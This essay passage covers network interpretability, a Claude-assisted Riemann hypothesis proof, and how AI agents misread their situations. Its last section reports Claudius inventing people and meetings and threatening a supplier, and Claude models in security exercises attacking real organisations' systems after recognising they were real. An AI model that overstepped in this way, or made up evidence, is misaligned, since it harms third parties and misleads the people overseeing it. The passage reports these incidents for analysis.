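Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. One network, which draws a skull, evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the software bred variations of them. The researchers used the standard training method to make another network draw the same skull. The evolved network had orderly parts that built on one another, while the trained network's internal structure was jumbled. Varying the evolved network's weights also tended to change the picture in meaningful ways, which was much less true of the trained network.

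The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so no test of their answers could tell them apart. The difference between them matters only when a network has to change. A network with a dozen ways of adding would have to learn a better method a dozen times instead of once. Kumar and colleagues expect this disadvantage to be greatest at the edge of human knowledge, which is also where people now claim superintelligence. Examples are few there, and a network has to extend general principles to new cases.

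Kumar and colleagues say their evidence comes from a toy domain, and they don't claim that all training has this result. A network that only draws one skull also gains little from being well organised. A language model, by contrast, has to handle many kinds of text with a limited number of weights, which should favour reusing whatever works.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does reuse some features across tasks. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active when the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*. If the journal was founded in 1960, the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They also found that the model's middle layers represented the same text in English, French and Chinese with many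 of the same features, and that a smaller model shared fewer of them across languages. This is what one would expect if representations improve as models grow, an optimistic view that Kumar and colleagues question.

Other results suggest that networks' representations are more fragmented. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent, to see whether a single representation served them all. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It usually worked for countries and often failed for numbers, although the researchers note that their lens may be bad at finding numbers.

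Published examples probably make the networks look tidier than they are, because a research method that gives satisfying results for a quarter of prompts will tend to succeed where the model is well organised. I think the hypothesis is still open for large models. A direct test would be to train a model on a better way of solving problems in one subject and see whether it then used it in another.

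### Why the inside of a network doesn't settle reference

The Othello experiments show that a network can have and use a world model, but not that the model is about Othello. A program generated the 20 million games by choosing moves at random, without using any discs. If people in a theatre with 64 seats put on red or blue hats according to the same rules, the lists of moves would be identical, and so would the network trained on them. Nothing inside the network could therefore make its states about discs rather than hats.

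Yuan and Søgaard call their result "grounding", meaning that they could match the network's internal layout to the board's. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such matches too easy to find. They do care whether the network uses its internal state, and researchers can show that it does by editing the state and changing the network's moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still want to know what training selected the state for, which is a fact about the network's past.

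The same goes for Claude and Texas. Swapping the features shows that the model's internal state plays the role a representation of Texas should play. Those who think a concept's role gives it meaning can count this as direct evidence of meaning, and those who think words can refer to things through chains of speakers can add that the training text came from people writing about Texas. Harnad could accept all these experiments and still reply that the model has never had any contact with Texas itself.

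Researchers can test a model's reports about itself more fully, because both the report and the state it describes are inside the network. If Claude accepts the word "bread" as its own after an experimenter injects a state into the network, the experimenter can remove that state and watch Claude disown the word. This shows that the report depends on the injected state. Whether the state is about the bread that people eat again depends on where the state came from.

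## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude

Anyone can download the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found in the autumn of 2026. Within a day of its release, other people had checked every step by computer, so the hypothesis is almost certainly true. It is much less clear whether any person understands why it is true. The evidence is weakest on whether Claude had an insight while helping to find the proof.

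### Zeros and prime numbers

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are whole numbers above 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25 per cent of the first hundred whole numbers are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of the first million. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For the first trillion numbers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), it predicts about 37.6 billion and is wrong by only 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can get.

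Bernhard Riemann studied the errors in 1859 by means of the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, it is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had already shown that multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)) for every prime *p* gives the same value. This works because each whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors produces each term of the sum once. The zeta function therefore contains information about all the primes.

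Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. A zero is a point where the function equals 0. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial because they are easy to find. It also has infinitely many others, all with a real part (the horizontal coordinate) between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line.

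To connect the zeros with the primes, give each prime *p* and each of its powers the weight log *p*, and let *ψ*(*x*) be the total weight of the numbers up to *x*. For example, *ψ*(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.8. The total is always roughly *x*, and an exact formula gives the difference:

*ψ*(*x*) = *x* − Σ *x*^*ρ* / *ρ* − (small terms)

The sum is over the nontrivial zeros *ρ*. Each zero contributes a wave whose height grows like *x*^*β*, where *β* is the zero's real part. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so if one had a real part of 0.4, another would have one of 0.6. If all the zeros are on the line, every wave grows only like √*x*. Near *x* = 10^100, a wave from a zero at 0.6 would be about ten billion times as high as one from a similar zero on the line.

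By 2021, computers had confirmed that the first twelve trillion or so zeros are on the critical line, and mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Few of them doubted that it was true, and they hoped a proof would explain why.

### From August to November

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about sixty subagents, which tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the nontrivial zeros are on the critical line, up from the previous record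 of 41.6 per cent.

That is not two-thirds of a proof, because even showing that 100 per cent of the zeros are on the line would leave room for exceptions, provided they were rare enough. In the same sense, 0 per cent of whole numbers are perfect squares, although there are infinitely many squares. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

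AI systems then produced many results in other areas. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of another of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October it released 706 more results at once, by the count of the newsletter Understanding AI.

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website on 20 November, saying he believed that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version for the Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, instead of as a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Claude had already written Lean on a large scale. According to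 Anthropic, it formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August, and people wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem.

Alpöge said a written version would be unreadable, and many outlets reported that he had a draft of more than 250,000 pages. He has since apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

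### A chain in place of repeated zeros

Alpöge's note describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the counterpart of the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. He built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated several times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

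Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with calculus. For instance, *x*² has a double zero at 0, and its derivative, 2*x*, is zero there too. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so Stepanov's method needs a substitute for repetition.

Alpöge says he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the research towards the corresponding case for whole numbers. This led him and Claude to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift taking the place of a repeat. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the step that Alpöge singles out as Claude's, in which Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts to control the sum of weights up to *X*.

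A toy calculation shows why that length might be natural. Each further lift adds the same amount to the gain, while the cost grows with the square of the number of lifts. Suppose a chain of *m* lifts proved that *m* × *R* ≤ *X* + *m*², where *R* is the error to be limited. Dividing by *m* gives

*R* ≤ *X*/*m* + *m*

The right-hand side is smallest when *m* = √*X*, and *R* is then at most 2√*X*. Apart from slowly growing factors, this is the size of error the hypothesis allows. The real inequality is far more complicated. Alpöge expected the line about √*X* to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could have been.

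### What the checkers established

A formal proof justifies each step by a definition, an axiom or an earlier result. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is a multiple of four, one writes the number as 2*k*, rewrites its square as 2*k* × 2*k* and then as 4 × *k*², and names the rule that permits each rewriting. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that the rules permit those steps, and it works the same way however long the proof is. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran several checkers on Alpöge's files, and HeadTopics reports that one of them accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

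A contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) says a Lean proof can mislead people in two ways, by exploiting a flaw in the software or by proving the wrong theorem. For example, the zeta function has no zeros where the real part of *s* is greater than 1, so a version of the hypothesis that accidentally covered only that region would be easy to prove but worthless.

A formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported it over a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, the statement is that if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

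On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full. They certified the proof because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, the code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Their checks and Sutherland's covered the obvious ways the proof could have gone wrong.

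| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof assumes something it should prove | Sutherland found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The kernel has a bug | Checkers by other programmers, in other languages, repeated the work |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, relative to set theory |
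| Malicious code interferes | The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that doesn't run as a program |

Using more than one checker matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers who rewrite the kernel in another language are unlikely to reproduce the same bug. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. A mistake in the statement or the axioms would also get past every checker, but those are short, and experts had examined them long before the proof existed.

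The certificate applies only to the theorem. It provides no evidence about who had which idea, whether any of the ideas are new, or why the theorem is true.

The Clay Institute requires more for its prize. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. In December the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the money. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

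### Whether anyone understands the proof

Alpöge didn't fully understand the proof when he released it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had based his account of those parts on a machine-written summary, and he warned that the account "might make zero sense".

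Some mathematicians were angry. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about why things are true and that this proof doesn't explain why, while Andrew Granville of Montreal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions and some warmer ones, including that of James Maynard of Oxford, who said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

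Understanding can be partial, and some of it came quickly. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists what happened within ten days:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than the original.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition, which AI models wrote under his direction, and later a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
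- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account in the same way and listed the steps it still takes on trust.
- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the Lean code line by line.

A number theorist who reads the outline can probably follow the strategy, which no one except perhaps Alpöge could do on 20 November. Following the strategy is still much less than understanding every part. According to International Business Times, no journal had published a complete account for human readers as of December.

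The best-known complaint about the proof may have been about something else. The New Indian Express quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, as saying "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". He compared the work to strip-mining. The newspaper presents this as his response to the Riemann proof but gives no date or source for the quotation, and he might have been speaking about Navier–Stokes or OpenAI's bulk release. He did comment more mildly on the Riemann proof, saying that it would take time to digest and that there was at least a human author to consult.

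### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than the critics who want a better explanation. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone else's word, because in principle they can check it for themselves.
2. To do this, they need ideas that they can grasp and share with one another.
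3. AI has produced a result that people can't grasp or share in this way.
4. Therefore, it hasn't given mathematicians what they want from a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that the usual explanation for their reliability is that they could, in principle, be formalized. That makes it hard to claim that a formal proof gives less certainty than an ordinary one. Mathematicians have begun to act on this. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on Navier–Stokes, held back a result because nobody had yet verified it in Lean.

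A person could in principle check the Riemann proof by hand. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, it would take about sixteen and a half years. She would then no longer depend on anyone's word, but she might still have no idea why the theorem is true. Checking a proof for oneself is therefore different from understanding it, and De Toffoli and Duede's case depends on the value of understanding.

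On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a rival 940-page draft proof that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and saw no major gaps. About ninety people and their coding agents then formalised the draft. McBurnett reports that the group found 293 statements false as printed, and that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The argument is therefore circular unless it proves that step independently.

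So an expert could follow a proof, find it convincing and still miss a fatal fault, which formalisation then revealed. De Toffoli and Duede could fairly reply that Masullo himself said the draft was unfit for submission, so it wasn't a finished proof. The case shows that following the ideas in an argument this long is a poor substitute for checking the details, though it doesn't show that intelligibility is unimportant.

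One can also accept their main point without using the word "proof" as they do. It seems clearer to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and that mathematicians still want an explanation. If a proof has to provide understanding, the hypothesis is now certain but unproved, which is a strange description of a theorem whose derivation from the axioms anyone can inspect.

### The four-colour theorem

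Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, one could remove that country, colour the rest with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use, so the smallest map can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, showed that every map must contain at least one of them, and had the computer confirm that none could occur in the smallest map needing five colours.

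The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof of the four color theorem, so belief in the theorem depended partly on an experiment with a machine. Mathematicians came to accept it anyway, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof.

The four-colour precedent supports accepting the Riemann proof as a proof. It is a weaker answer to people who want to understand the proof, because mathematicians always understood how the four-colour proof worked and left only the long list of cases to the computer. On 20 November, by contrast, nobody could explain the whole Riemann argument, even in outline. The precedent also gives a reason to doubt that a better explanation will always turn up, since after fifty years nobody has found a proof of the four-colour theorem that a person could check without a computer.

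The Riemann proof may be easier to explain, because it isn't mainly a long list of cases. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years. Specialists already understand most of that work separately, so they mainly need to learn how the proof connects it.

### Explanations written by AI

AI may do much of that explaining. Before the proof appeared, Tao argued in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. He thought the most valuable part was finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". The shorter version of the Riemann proof is a step in that direction, but at 300,000 lines it is still far too long for anyone to read.

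Tao described AI's record at explaining mathematics as "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry through the interesting ones. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful, and imagine AI agents condensing a large library of machine-made mathematics into a form people can use. McBurnett mentions that Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, and that he says he held these views before then.

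A fluent explanation can be false, like Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. Formal proof offers some protection, because if an exposition links each claim to the code, readers can check that the code proves it. But an exposition could still leave out the central idea even if every claim in it were true, and no checker detects the omission.

A better test is whether mathematicians who have read the explanation can tell which related problems the method will solve and where it will fail, as someone who understands the proof should be able to do. Within ten days Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, had applied the method to the "extended" hypothesis for whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems. This shows that the method works beyond the original problem, but an AI may have done much of the work, so it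 doesn't show that a person understood the method well enough to extend it.

### Whether Claude had an insight

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador says Claude's approach looks more like brute force than insight. He compares it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. He describes a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, and says an AI trained on the literature of every field can search that tree widely as well as deeply.

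As evidence, Zador compared five formal proofs, three of which people had found without AI. The steps of the Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields out of 35, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software generated the comparison, sorting steps partly by the names of their files. The figures also describe the finished proof, not the search for it. A person who noticed a deep connection between distant subjects would produce a proof with many links between fields too.

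Brute force alone can't explain the proof, because even ten options at each of a hundred steps would give 10^100 arguments to try. Deep Blue examined about two hundred million positions a second, whereas Claude's first attempt in August consisted of 650 ideas. Something in the model must have been selecting which ideas were worth trying. AlphaGo may be a better comparison, because it also searched but used trained networks to guide it towards promising moves. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) likens the proof to Move 37, a startling play that helped AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This kind of judgement is impressive, but it isn't yet insight, because a system can pick a good move without representing why it is good.

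Tao's forecasts seem to be evidence of insight, since he had said that the problem needed something new. In March, according to Understanding AI, he told an interviewer that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. In October, 35 days before the announcement, he said that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come around 2050. The October forecast about AI was wrong, but the March forecast about mathematics may have been right. Zador reports that nobody has yet found a new kind of mathematics in the proof, but the chain of lifts could be the new connection. In Boden's terms, the proof would then be a very long exploration of existing mathematics that didn't transform the rules.

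Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, so almost everyone underestimated what the models could do. But that mistake doesn't show how the model found the proof or whether doing so took insight.

The most direct evidence is Alpöge's account. He credits Claude with dozens of steps that amazed him, and says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's suggestion of √*X* is the strongest candidate for an insight, because it made a method from one setting work in another and seems natural in retrospect. But we know about it only from Alpöge, who admits he hadn't mastered Claude's parts of the argument. He had little to gain as a mathematician from giving the credit away, but he worked for Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading the day before, and he was praising its main product. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical interpretation of it.

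His account also describes joint work. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge chose the direction and had prepared for this problem since he was a student. OpenAI may also have contributed, since thezvi traces the first entry in Alpöge's timeline, a "Stepanov determinant" dated 6 October, to an OpenAI announcement.

The August result is better evidence about what Claude can do without an expert, because Sumner contributed almost no mathematics. Claude combined published work in a way that specialists had missed. Anthropic describes the decisive step as treating the zeros on and off the line together, as parts of one space. That sounds like dropping an unnecessary restriction, as the students did with the plus sign in the matchstick puzzle. This description too comes from the developer, but Anthropic published detailed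 transcripts, so others can look for where the approach changed.

The same kind of record for October and November would show whether Claude gave a reason for √*X* when it first proposed it, or tried several lengths and kept the one that worked. Mathematicians could also give the unfinished chain to a fresh copy of the model whose training data ends before November, after changing one of the quantities that determine the right length so that it is no longer √*X*. If Claude had only matched the problem to a familiar square root, it would probably suggest √*X* again.

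## How AI agents read their situation in practical work

Lean accepted a step in the Riemann proof only if it followed from the rules, but most practical work has no such check. An AI agent is a language model whose harness lets it take a long series of actions with little supervision. If it misreads what people want from it, or where it is, it may carry on for days before anything stops it. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which can show that a kind of failure happens and how it developed, but not how common it is. The cause is often uncertain, because an agent that seems not to understand its work may also have had poor tools or false information.

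### The shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the part of the wholesalers.

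Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for dangerous goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

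Anthropic's employees got a 25 per cent discount. When one of them remarked that employees made up 99 per cent of the customers, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

These mistakes probably had different causes. Claudius priced the cubes without research, which a better stock system could prevent. Lack of information can't explain why it kept giving discounts, at least at first, because it had just agreed that they made no sense. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius treated hagglers as users who needed help, and it agreed with the critic of its discounts to please them too. But Anthropic also says that memory was a serious problem, so Claudius may have lost track of its new policy.

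### A blue blazer and a red tie

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television cartoon The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

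Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a fictitious meeting with security at which it was told that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

Claudius reached a correct view of what it was, but only by inventing evidence. Someone who has an insight can say what was wrong with their earlier view, whereas Claudius replaced one false story with another that happened to let it stop acting on the first. The second story was also in its notes, where it could mislead Claudius later.

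The instructions had told Claudius that it was a digital agent, so missing context can't fully explain the episode. Each false claim may have made the next more likely, because a model continues the text it has, and a speaker who has visited a house to sign a contract is usually a person. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode, but that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For instance, Claudius had discovered that it was using Slack when its instructions said email, so it had some reason to doubt what people had told it.

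### What improved the shop

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes Claudius running on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

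Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. A checklist makes a bad price less likely even if Claudius still sees a haggling customer the same way. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and the employees were tiring of pressing for discounts, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed. To separate them, someone would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

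Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive didn't help much. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

In some of the later mistakes, Claudius plainly misread what kind of situation it was in. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and someone then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. In another case, an engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Few shopkeepers know that law, but the model may well have been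 able to describe it if asked. If so, it failed to recognise that a friendly offer about onions was a futures contract.

People corrected both mistakes, so it is unclear whether the agents would have reinterpreted the situation without help. Anthropic also handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found more ways to get things for free. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-written summary, puts the losses in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had nevertheless led to AI-run shops and cafés by the following June.

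### Real organisations taken for parts of an exercise

Claudius's customers were mostly playing games with it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had made the opposite mistake, treating real organisations as part of a game. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which models were told that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises. Three models reached the systems of real organisations and at first took them for part of the exercise. The models responded differently when signs appeared that the systems were real.

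| Model | How it read the signs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised in all four runs that the target was real, and in two reasoned that it must still belong to the exercise | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected early that the setting was real, then argued itself out of it | Carried on |
| An internal research model | Noticed late in the run that the target had no connection with the exercise | Stopped without a prompt |

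Mythos 5 is the most interesting case because it considered the right interpretation, that it was on the real internet, and reasoned that what it was about to do would then be unacceptable. It then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, a natural mistake for a model whose training text ended before then. When strangers' automated systems later reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

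By then hardly any evidence could have changed Mythos 5's conclusion. Designers of such exercises add realistic details, so a realistic detail is weak evidence that a setting is real. But Mythos 5 attributed every new event to the designers, including events that would have been strange in an exercise. It reinterpreted each part to fit its guess about the whole, instead of revising the guess when a part didn't fit, as Gadamer's reader of Swift does.

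The people Mythos 5 worked for had told it something false, which a person would also have believed at first. But Anthropic thinks the trouble Mythos 5 had to go to would probably have made a human participant realise that this was no longer just an exercise. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had identified its surroundings correctly but went wrong because this didn't change what it did.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found these incidents in six of them, or about one in 23,500. That figure doesn't show how often the models misread such situations, because it counts all the runs, and most may never have presented a model with a real system and signs that it was real. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which would be consistent with models improving, but the three had different tasks and met different signs. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

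### Six days to write a research paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate instructions and plenty of criticism. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data a model receives has shifted away from what it is used to. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computation and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

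The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers. People stepped in only for logistics, such as a bug in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made forecasts had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers scored poorly, one getting a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers complained of badly chosen data and experiments, a lack of original results and prose that was very hard to follow. One agent had tried a few signals for detecting shifted data, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal of that type would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

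The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers said they had had similar ideas early on. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of invented or hand-picked examples and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and tried no new ones in the remaining days. Both finished with more than half of their computation budget unused.

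The agents could have noticed that something was wrong. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, though it mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and repairing individual experiments. They never abandoned a project and started again, although they could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed attempts.

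This looks like a failure of reconstrual, and a more telling one than Claudius's discounts, because the agents had time, tools and repeated evidence that their approach was failing. Kirgis and his co-authors disagree about the cause. Their explanations include a lack of creativity, a tendency to get locked into a belief, and functional fixedness, which means seeing a thing only in its usual role. The task may also have encouraged the behaviour, since it required a paper and didn't allow the agents to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

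To test whether the harness caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. The new agent found better data, but it again tested its ideas too weakly and produced nothing original. It also used up its whole budget in just over two days. A fault in one particular harness is therefore an unlikely explanation, but both harnesses could still have lacked something important, such as a good way to keep track of instructions over several days.

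The study has other limits. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the organisers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Nobody asked a human researcher to do the same work in six days, so we don't know how much of the failure came from the deadline. Stronger models have appeared since. GPT-6 Astra rewrote its programs in the ARC-AGI-3 games when their predictions failed, but those games show the result of every move, whereas in research a weak experiment can make a good idea look bad.

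### Who found the enzyme system

Kirgis's agents gave up good leads too early, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced that another group of agents had picked out a good one. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database and found over 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They chose 20 for a closer look. An agent noticed a row of short repeated pieces of DNA beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

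Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the prompt asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. If the agents had little other guidance, one of them decided for itself that the repeats mattered. Critics who say that machines can't pick out what is relevant would have to explain that choice.

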